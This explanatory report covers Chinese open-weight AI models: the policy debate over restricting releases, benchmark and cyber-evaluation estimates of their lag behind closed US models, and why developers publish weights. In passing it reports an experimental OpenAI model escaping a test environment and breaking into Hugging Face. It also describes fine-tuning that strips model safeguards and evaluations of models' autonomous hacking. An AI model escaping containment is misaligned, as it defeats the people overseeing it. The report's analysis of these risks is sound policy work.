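# Chinese open-weight AI models and the limits of unilateral restriction

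## What open weights are and what a rival's release is said to show

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The most capable models overall, known as the frontier, have mostly been American and closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters private and lets others use the model only through a service. The best Chinese open models have tended to trail the closed American ones by months rather than years.

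The United States can forbid its companies to publish weights, decide who may use its best closed models, or keep Chinese models out of American businesses, but it cannot, on its own, stop a company in Beijing or Hangzhou from putting a similar model on the internet. Some people conclude that acting alone is pointless, while others conclude only that it is not enough, so the American and Chinese governments should agree on rules.

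### What publishing the weights allows

A large language model consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that those operations use. Training is the slow, expensive process of adjusting the weights until the model's output is good, and the finished weights are stored as files. Anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model. Users of a closed model don't get the files. They send prompts to the developer's servers and receive answers, and the developer can log or filter these exchanges or close a user's account.

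Publishing the weights removes that intermediary. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models, that the smallest variants, with around a billion parameters, can run on a smartphone, while flagships with hundreds of billions or a trillion need powerful computers, which users can own or rent. Running a model privately has ordinary uses. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model reportedly escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main Western platform for distributing open models. According to JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, commercially hosted models then blocked Hugging Face's forensic work on the attack, so the company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

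Anyone with the files can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular task. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 200,000 published derivatives, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

Users can also train away a model's safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and the results of that training are stored in the same numbers that users can change. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says that removing the safeguards sometimes takes minutes. He cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The anecdote shows that the model no longer refused, but not that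 the answer was correct or that it added anything to what a determined person could already find. The harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools allow is called marginal risk, and much of the later dispute is about its size.

Finally, anyone can pass the files on, though licences set some conditions. Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 came out under standard permissive software licences, while *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the licence of Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Such terms constrain companies that worry about lawsuits. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source" because developers usually keep the training data and code private.

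A developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. It can take down the download page, but the copies remain, and a later fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. This is hardly disputed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter opposing restrictions, also signed by Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other organisations, concedes that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tying the openness of a release to demonstrated safety, starts from the same fact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls the misuse of open-weight models a matter of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can still withdraw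 or restore access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes an American developer restoring service after a dispute with the administration.

### The Chinese developers

Four Chinese developers come up repeatedly. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, set off a fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares that was the largest one-day loss in value of any company in American stock-market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family, which in September 2025 overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded language-model family on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI, a startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models. It announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Z.ai, a Tsinghua University spinoff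 that news reports often still call by its old name, Zhipu, makes the GLM models.

The field includes more than these four. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models. In December 2025, Chinese models held 23 of the top 25 places among open models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The brief warns that developers can game such leaderboards, but it is hard to attribute so wide a margin to gaming.

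### Three kinds of restriction

People who say "restriction doesn't work" may have any of three policies in mind, and a rival's open model affects each of them differently.

A release restriction is a rule on whether a country's own developers may publish weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes two forms. One is a mandatory staged release, in which access widens as the developer studies the effects, and the other is government review of a model's licence before its weights are released. Such rules are meant to keep dangerous tools, such as models trained on biological data, away from people who would misuse them. A rival's open model works against these rules because someone who cannot get the American weights downloads the Chinese ones instead, as does a legitimate startup that would have preferred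 the American model.

An access restriction governs who may use a closed model or receive its weights. Companies adopt these restrictions themselves. Ding and Anderson describe in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* how Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. Excluded users have no equivalent until somebody publishes a model that matches the withheld one at the task in question, so how long the restriction works depends on the lag between closed and open models.

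A market restriction is a rule on whether people and firms at home may use, host or buy a foreign model. By early September 2026, according to Sharma, the Trump administration was reportedly considering whether to put Moonshot on a trade blacklist and issue an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* lists further proposals, including an emergency declaration to restrict commercial transactions, disclosure requirements and warning letters from regulators. Every limit Congress has enacted applies through the government's own purchasing. Critics of wider bans usually object that they bind the wrong people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that open weights carry special dangers, but in a July statement quoted by news.baeke.info (2026), he dismissed a ban on business use as a defence against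 misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

His position shows why it is a mistake to sort everyone into supporters and opponents of openness. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open weights as a category. It wants safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with chip controls and an end to industrial-scale distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chip controls affect whether the rival can build the model at all, so they fall outside the three kinds of restriction above.

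### The futility argument, step by step

Export-control officials have long had a term for the underlying thought. "Foreign availability" means that buyers can get a comparable item from suppliers outside the controlling country's reach, and it counts as a reason for not controlling the item. Applied to AI models, the argument runs like this:

1. A rival country's developers can build models close to the frontier.
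2. They will publish the weights.
3. The published weights will reach the people whom the restriction targets.
4. So the restriction prevents little harm, while the country that imposes it bears heavy costs.

The Just Security essay on technological power argues that restricting releases by shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress and would steer the world's universities, startups and governments towards Chinese models, though it grants that export controls on chips buy time. The industry letter makes a milder argument, warning against "premature restrictions" that push innovation overseas. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes but disagrees with, objects to market restrictions on the grounds that a ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers from using the models, "while bad actors abroad would simply download them."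 As evidence of the harm restrictions could do, Schnapper-Casteras cites a letter from the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other signatories, along with a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products.

Each step rests on a different fact, and the facts can change independently.

The claim that a rival can build near-frontier models depends on how far behind it is and on what keeps that lag short. One September 2026 estimate put the lag at three to six months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that it might widen to nine. Some of what keeps it short comes from the United States. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes Chinese developers training on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which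 a US rule has restricted since 19 November, and recounts American companies' accusations of unauthorised distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains. According to Reuters, Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has already been delayed, and a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. If those accounts are right, the rival's ability to keep up depends partly on American policy, though the futility argument tends to treat it as a given.

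Whether Chinese developers release their weights depends on the business plans of a handful of companies and the permission of the Chinese government, both of which could change. Alibaba unveiled its latest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights, and Beijing has drafted export controls that could reach China's leading models. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster reads the government's position as an unresolved tension between openness and control.

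Whether publishing a model's weights makes it available to the people a restriction targets depends on who they are. A model with trillions of parameters is no use to an amateur with a laptop unless somebody hosts it, but a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group with rented servers may be able to run it themselves. Some attackers clearly do gain access. Ding and Anderson report researchers' findings that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. MacCarthy replies that most users get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of those companies. A rival's published model can also be close to the frontier in general but well behind it in the one capability that worried the regulator. Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did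 something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The conclusion also depends on how much harm a delay of some months prevents, given what defenders do with the time, and on how much the country imposing the restriction loses by it. Neither quantity appears in the first three steps. Someone could accept that the restriction prevents little harm without accepting that the country loses much, or the reverse.

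### The opposite inference

If the first three steps are all true, each country's exposure to misuse depends on the least cautious capable publisher anywhere. Its own restraint covers only part of the supply, so the other side's restraint becomes more valuable to it. The facts behind the futility argument would then support an agreement between the two sides.

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper call for US-Chinese cooperation on open models in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). They argue that open models cross borders through channels nobody can fully monitor, and that a serious incident would bring a public backlash against open models in both countries. They add that researchers anywhere can inspect published weights and test them against a standard, which they cannot do with closed models, so neither government has to take the other's word. They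 propose starting with a bilateral technical working group rather than a treaty. MacCarthy also sees cooperation with China as the way to deal with offshore companies, which American law cannot reach. He would make compliance with US safety rules a condition of entry to the American market, partly to have something to bargain with. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is more cautious. It recommends that the two sides first exchange information on assessing and reducing risks, and take up release restrictions, if at all, only after they have built some trust.

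The argument for an agreement holds only if Beijing wants one and can make its companies comply. Publishers of capable models must also be few enough that two governments have authority over most of them. The leaderboard of late 2025 suggests they are, though it also included France's Mistral.

### Resilience instead of restriction

A third group thinks both camps put too much weight on controlling who has the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including bans on open weights. They call it infeasible to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become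 increasingly draconian to keep working. They also call it brittle, because a society that relies on keeping models scarce is unprepared if someone leaks the weights or a rival trains its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, a concept they take from earlier work on governing technology and define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They treat the release of a dangerous open model as a shock, and argue that policy should make shocks less likely to cause harm and the harm less severe. They group the measures in four categories. The first is the general health of institutions such as the free press. The second is groundwork, such as research funding and technical expertise in government. The third is specific defences that help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and getting defenders to adopt AI. The fourth includes promoting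 competition through open model releases. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that measures in this last category might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever came about, so they recommend them cautiously, for now.

The two returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, this time addressing open models directly. Models anyone can get are "at most a few months" behind the frontier, they write, and if nonproliferation can delay access only by that long, the urgent task is to prepare for these capabilities to become widely available. Such preparation includes AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening laboratories' orders for synthetic DNA. They do allow that pre-deployment evaluation, done well, could give defenders more time. Governments have done so little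 to prepare, they suggest, because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a company by itself.

The resilience position depends less on China than the other two do, since its measures would help against a leaked American model as much as against a published Chinese one. But it depends on those measures working, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found little concrete research on how well they perform against AI risks. Funding is also small. The report lists grants of up to £4 million in total from the UK's AI Security Institute for protecting societal systems, and compares known spending on resilience with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

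## How far Chinese open models trail the closed frontier

Estimates from 2026 put the lag at between two and nine months. Each is calculated in roughly the same way, by finding the closed model that matches an open one on some set of tests and counting the months between their release dates. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on tests of different skills under different conditions. The lag tends to be shortest on tests that developers choose themselves.

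### How the calculation works

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the rule as gap = D − T. D is the open model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the gap is 3.4 months. The best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months measure the age of the level that GLM-5.2 had reached. They don't give the time an open model would need to reach 60.

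A small difference in score can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. K2.6 is therefore five months behind, measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have tied with GPT-5 and been more than eight months behind. Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the data barely distinguish the two cases. The average lag over several models is more reliable than the lag of any one.

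### The British cyber evaluation

Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked how well frontier models can hack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is its first public estimate of how far open models lag. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each of which looked like a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model at release.

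One test consists of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could read and write up to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt, which limited how long it could work. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

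The other test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks without human help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled and finished about where Opus 4.5 did, which makes its lag just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had never been at the cyber frontier. Its lag is therefore more than seven months, and AISI's headline figure of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two.

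AISI puts less weight on the range results than on the narrow-task results, because it has fewer ranges and because it is hard to tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan. The range also has no defenders, and nothing happens to a model that sets off an alert.

In 2025, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap appears to have narrowed. The older estimate comes from internal evaluations of open models released between January and September 2025, and the newer one is based on two models. This is decent evidence that the best open models of spring 2026 were closer to the frontier than their predecessors, but weak evidence of a trend. UK AISI had published no newer estimate by late October.

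### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. This mixture-of-experts design saves computation because each token passes through only part of the network, but whoever runs the model still has to store all of it.

AISI tested K3 together with its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how they had to host the model.

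The main benchmark was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can from the flaw. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering the flawed code up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

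On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only the second model to finish any of UK AISI's multi-step simulations when the institute evaluated it in the spring. An open model first did so about three months later, but it still failed in most attempts.

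Irregular, a security company that ran K3 on its own machines, found similar results. K3 was the first open model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, the company's set of multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which requires open-ended research into flaws in real software. Irregular thinks open models are now limited more by poor reliability over long operations than by a lack of security knowledge.

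The two institutes did not convert K3's results into a lag in months, but earlier scores allow a rough lower limit. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported ExploitBench scores of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Both models date from April, so K3, at 32%, was more than about three months behind on building exploits. The comparison is approximate because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that report and 24% in the later one.

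K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off to see the most they could do, but paying customers get those models with the safeguards on. For an attacker, the difference between K3 and a public account with an American company would therefore be smaller than the scores suggest, and perhaps zero for requests that the company blocks.

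### General capability

In May, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch's index, since January 2026. An Epoch analysis from October 2025 had found a lag of three months, or about seven points. The general lag therefore grew slightly while UK AISI saw the lag in cyber capabilities shrink. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data to put the general lag at four to eight months.

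When Epoch AI compares countries instead, it finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average includes years when China was further behind. It also includes Chinese models with unpublished weights, so it isn't interchangeable with the earlier four-month figure.

The longest official estimate is for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI borrows its method from school testing, where it is known as item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is

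p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and rescales them so that 400 points mean tenfold odds of success. V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460 points between them amount to about 14 times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about once in 15 attempts.

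In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and the two with non-public tasks produced some of the widest gaps. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the scores were 46% and 79%. The gap was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, where the scores were 90% and 96%.

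Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months.

### Prices

At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. UK AISI also found that, on narrow tasks both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

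V4 Pro's price advantage looks much smaller next to a small American model. CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Much of the saving in the British figures therefore comes from using a smaller or cheaper class of model. American companies sell such models too, although of these two, only V4 Pro comes with weights that users can keep.

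### Why the estimates differ

The two models that several groups have tested show how far the answer depends on the test.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | All domains (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
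| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" (UK AISI) | weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All domains (CAISI) | GPT-5 | 8 months |

Some of the spread comes from training aimed at well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, written by people who run their own benchmark, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter analysis of Z.ai's next model, reports that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. This practice is common across the industry and inflates American scores too,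 so it can't explain the whole difference. Developers also choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, but a week later it failed to achieve code execution on any of the 41 browser flaws.

The measured lag also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting good results from a model. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai wrote for mathematics problems, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. UK AISI did no such tuning and says it probably underestimates the open models slightly. Testers who rent an open model from an outside hosting company may also get a degraded version, which would make the lag look longer. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce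 some of the developers' results.

Token limits may also distort the comparison. UK AISI has found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears and how fast the frontier seems to move. If closed models make better use of a long session, a low cap will hide part of their lead. AISI checked for this by repeating the narrow tests on its full set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

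A model can also be closer to the frontier in some skills than in others. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, yet it was far behind on exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that had learned from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation fits K3's scores, but it is still a guess, because outsiders can't see how K3 was trained. It fits GLM-5.2 less well, since CAISI found that model closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. The unevenness of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, is partly deliberate, because Moonshot cut back its cyber functions.

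### Biology

The evidence on biology is mostly about which questions the models will answer. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 was close to the frontier on written science questions, scoring 91% on GPQA-Diamond against 93% for Mythos Preview, and 75% against 83% on a set of olympiad-style problems. Both tests mix biology with physics and chemistry, and neither measures help with laboratory work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring this. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. To estimate a Chinese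 model's time lag in biology, researchers would need to run a similar experiment that includes the model. The cyber lag can't be used as that estimate, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other capabilities.

### When "near-frontier" is accurate

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses adopt them. The description is fair for bounded work such as answering questions and solving mathematics problems. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores are within a few points of Mythos Preview's. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, down from 15% earlier in the year. That percentage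 is a poor measure of how many months the Chinese models trail, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

The description is less accurate for longer or less familiar tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 14 points on a widely used set of software repair tasks and by 38 points on PortBench. In July 2026, K3 was not near the frontier at building working exploits or at completing most of the intrusions it attempted.

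Results from the autumn suggest that the gap then grew. When GLM-5.3 came out, it tied with K3 at 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported 47 points for K3.1 Pro, by then the best open model, and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis had revised its tests in the meantime, which must be why K3.1 Pro scored lower than the model it replaced. The Tom's Hardware article also cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Both are close to the six-to-nine-month lead that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide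 with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

These averages cover only closed models that an open one has already matched. They predict the next match only if progress is steady, and in April 2026 it wasn't. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and says its lag estimate does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent "within months".

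## Why Chinese developers publish weights and what Beijing may stop

Whether a Chinese model arrives four or eight months after its American counterpart matters to a release restriction only if the developer publishes the weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are under no obligation to do so. They publish because it benefits them in several ways and because the Chinese government has let them. In October 2026, the government proposed rules that would require a licence for the largest and highest-ranked models.

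### What the companies gain

The most basic reason Chinese developers publish weights is a shortage of chips. US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and a company that offers a model as a service needs hardware to serve its users as well as to train its next model. Users who download the weights run them on their own machines or rent capacity from a cloud company. Graham Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press, counts the chip shortage among the reasons startups publish.

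*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had five percent of American computing power, which put it two years behind. It also reports that the four biggest American technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion from their Chinese counterparts. Testers find that Chinese models lag by months, much less than Liang's two years. Efficient engineering, overseas data centres and the distillation that American companies complain about may explain part of the difference.

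When other companies serve a model, they collect the fees, which is presumably why Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

Foreign customers also distrust services hosted by Chinese companies. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), said in a 2025 interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers, so the customer's data goes there too. Customers can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

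Li also spoke openly about reputation. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing the attention DeepSeek's R1 received. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said, meaning that fame comes first and paid services follow. Webster adds that startups want this attention because it attracts investment and talent. The argument is strongest for little-known companies and weaker for Alibaba, which is already well known.

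Publication also puts pressure on American prices. Any hosting company can offer an open model, so hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of running it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was far cheaper than the Claude Opus models in the British cyber tests, though a small American model came close to its cost in the US government's tests. Webster notes that cheap open models threaten the business of the American giants, which Beijing might welcome as an answer to chip controls. There is little evidence that any developer publishes in order to hurt American rivals, since companies also undercut competitors simply to win customers.

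### Adoption abroad

The strategy has attracted users. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025, and they describe quick uptake in Africa and Latin America. They also report that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen in March 2026, the largest such family on the platform. The Just Security essay on open-source strategy puts the number above 200,000. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Z.ai sells access to its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

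These numbers measure availability better than use. A single company's automated systems can download the same files thousands of times, and many derivatives are experiments that nobody runs again. The Singaporean model is stronger evidence of use, because a government programme chose a Chinese base for work it intends to continue. Such a programme would also be affected if the next version of Qwen came without weights. The existing files would still work, but they would fall further behind the most advanced models every month.

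### The models that stay closed

Chinese companies disagree about whether publishing weights is worth it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max for paying API customers. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba between the technical team, which wanted to release the weights in full, and management, which put more value on API revenue. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

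That history makes Alibaba's later decision harder to interpret. In the autumn, Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, a decision Ding and Anderson discuss alongside the government's export proposal. The proposal may have played a part, but Alibaba was already withholding a flagship model's weights months before the proposal existed. Alibaba also owns data centres, which gives it an obvious reason to sell access to its best model.

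Other developers still publish weights but take more care first. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security risks and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the weights in August. Tencent cut back the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4, and Moonshot did the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would become capable enough in cyber, and soon in biology, to do real harm.

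Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. This is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because training away a refusal restores a skill the model already had, whereas teaching it a missing skill takes data and expertise. If the practice spreads, Chinese companies could keep publishing models that score well on general benchmarks but are less useful to attackers.

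### What Beijing wants from openness

The Chinese government has its own reasons to like open weights, some of them diplomatic. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up to offer development finance before anyone else proposed an alternative. WAICO mainly offers access to models, many of which its members can already download.

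Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, argues that countries that build on Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it." He is a scholar setting out a strategy, and Singapore's use of Qwen doesn't show that it has adopted any Chinese rule.

Publishing weights also helps China's chip industry. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it difficult to switch to another company's chips. When a popular model's weights are public, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to it without waiting for the developer. Liang told investors that domestic products were rapidly eroding Nvidia's software advantage, although matching one Nvidia chip still takes four of Huawei's.

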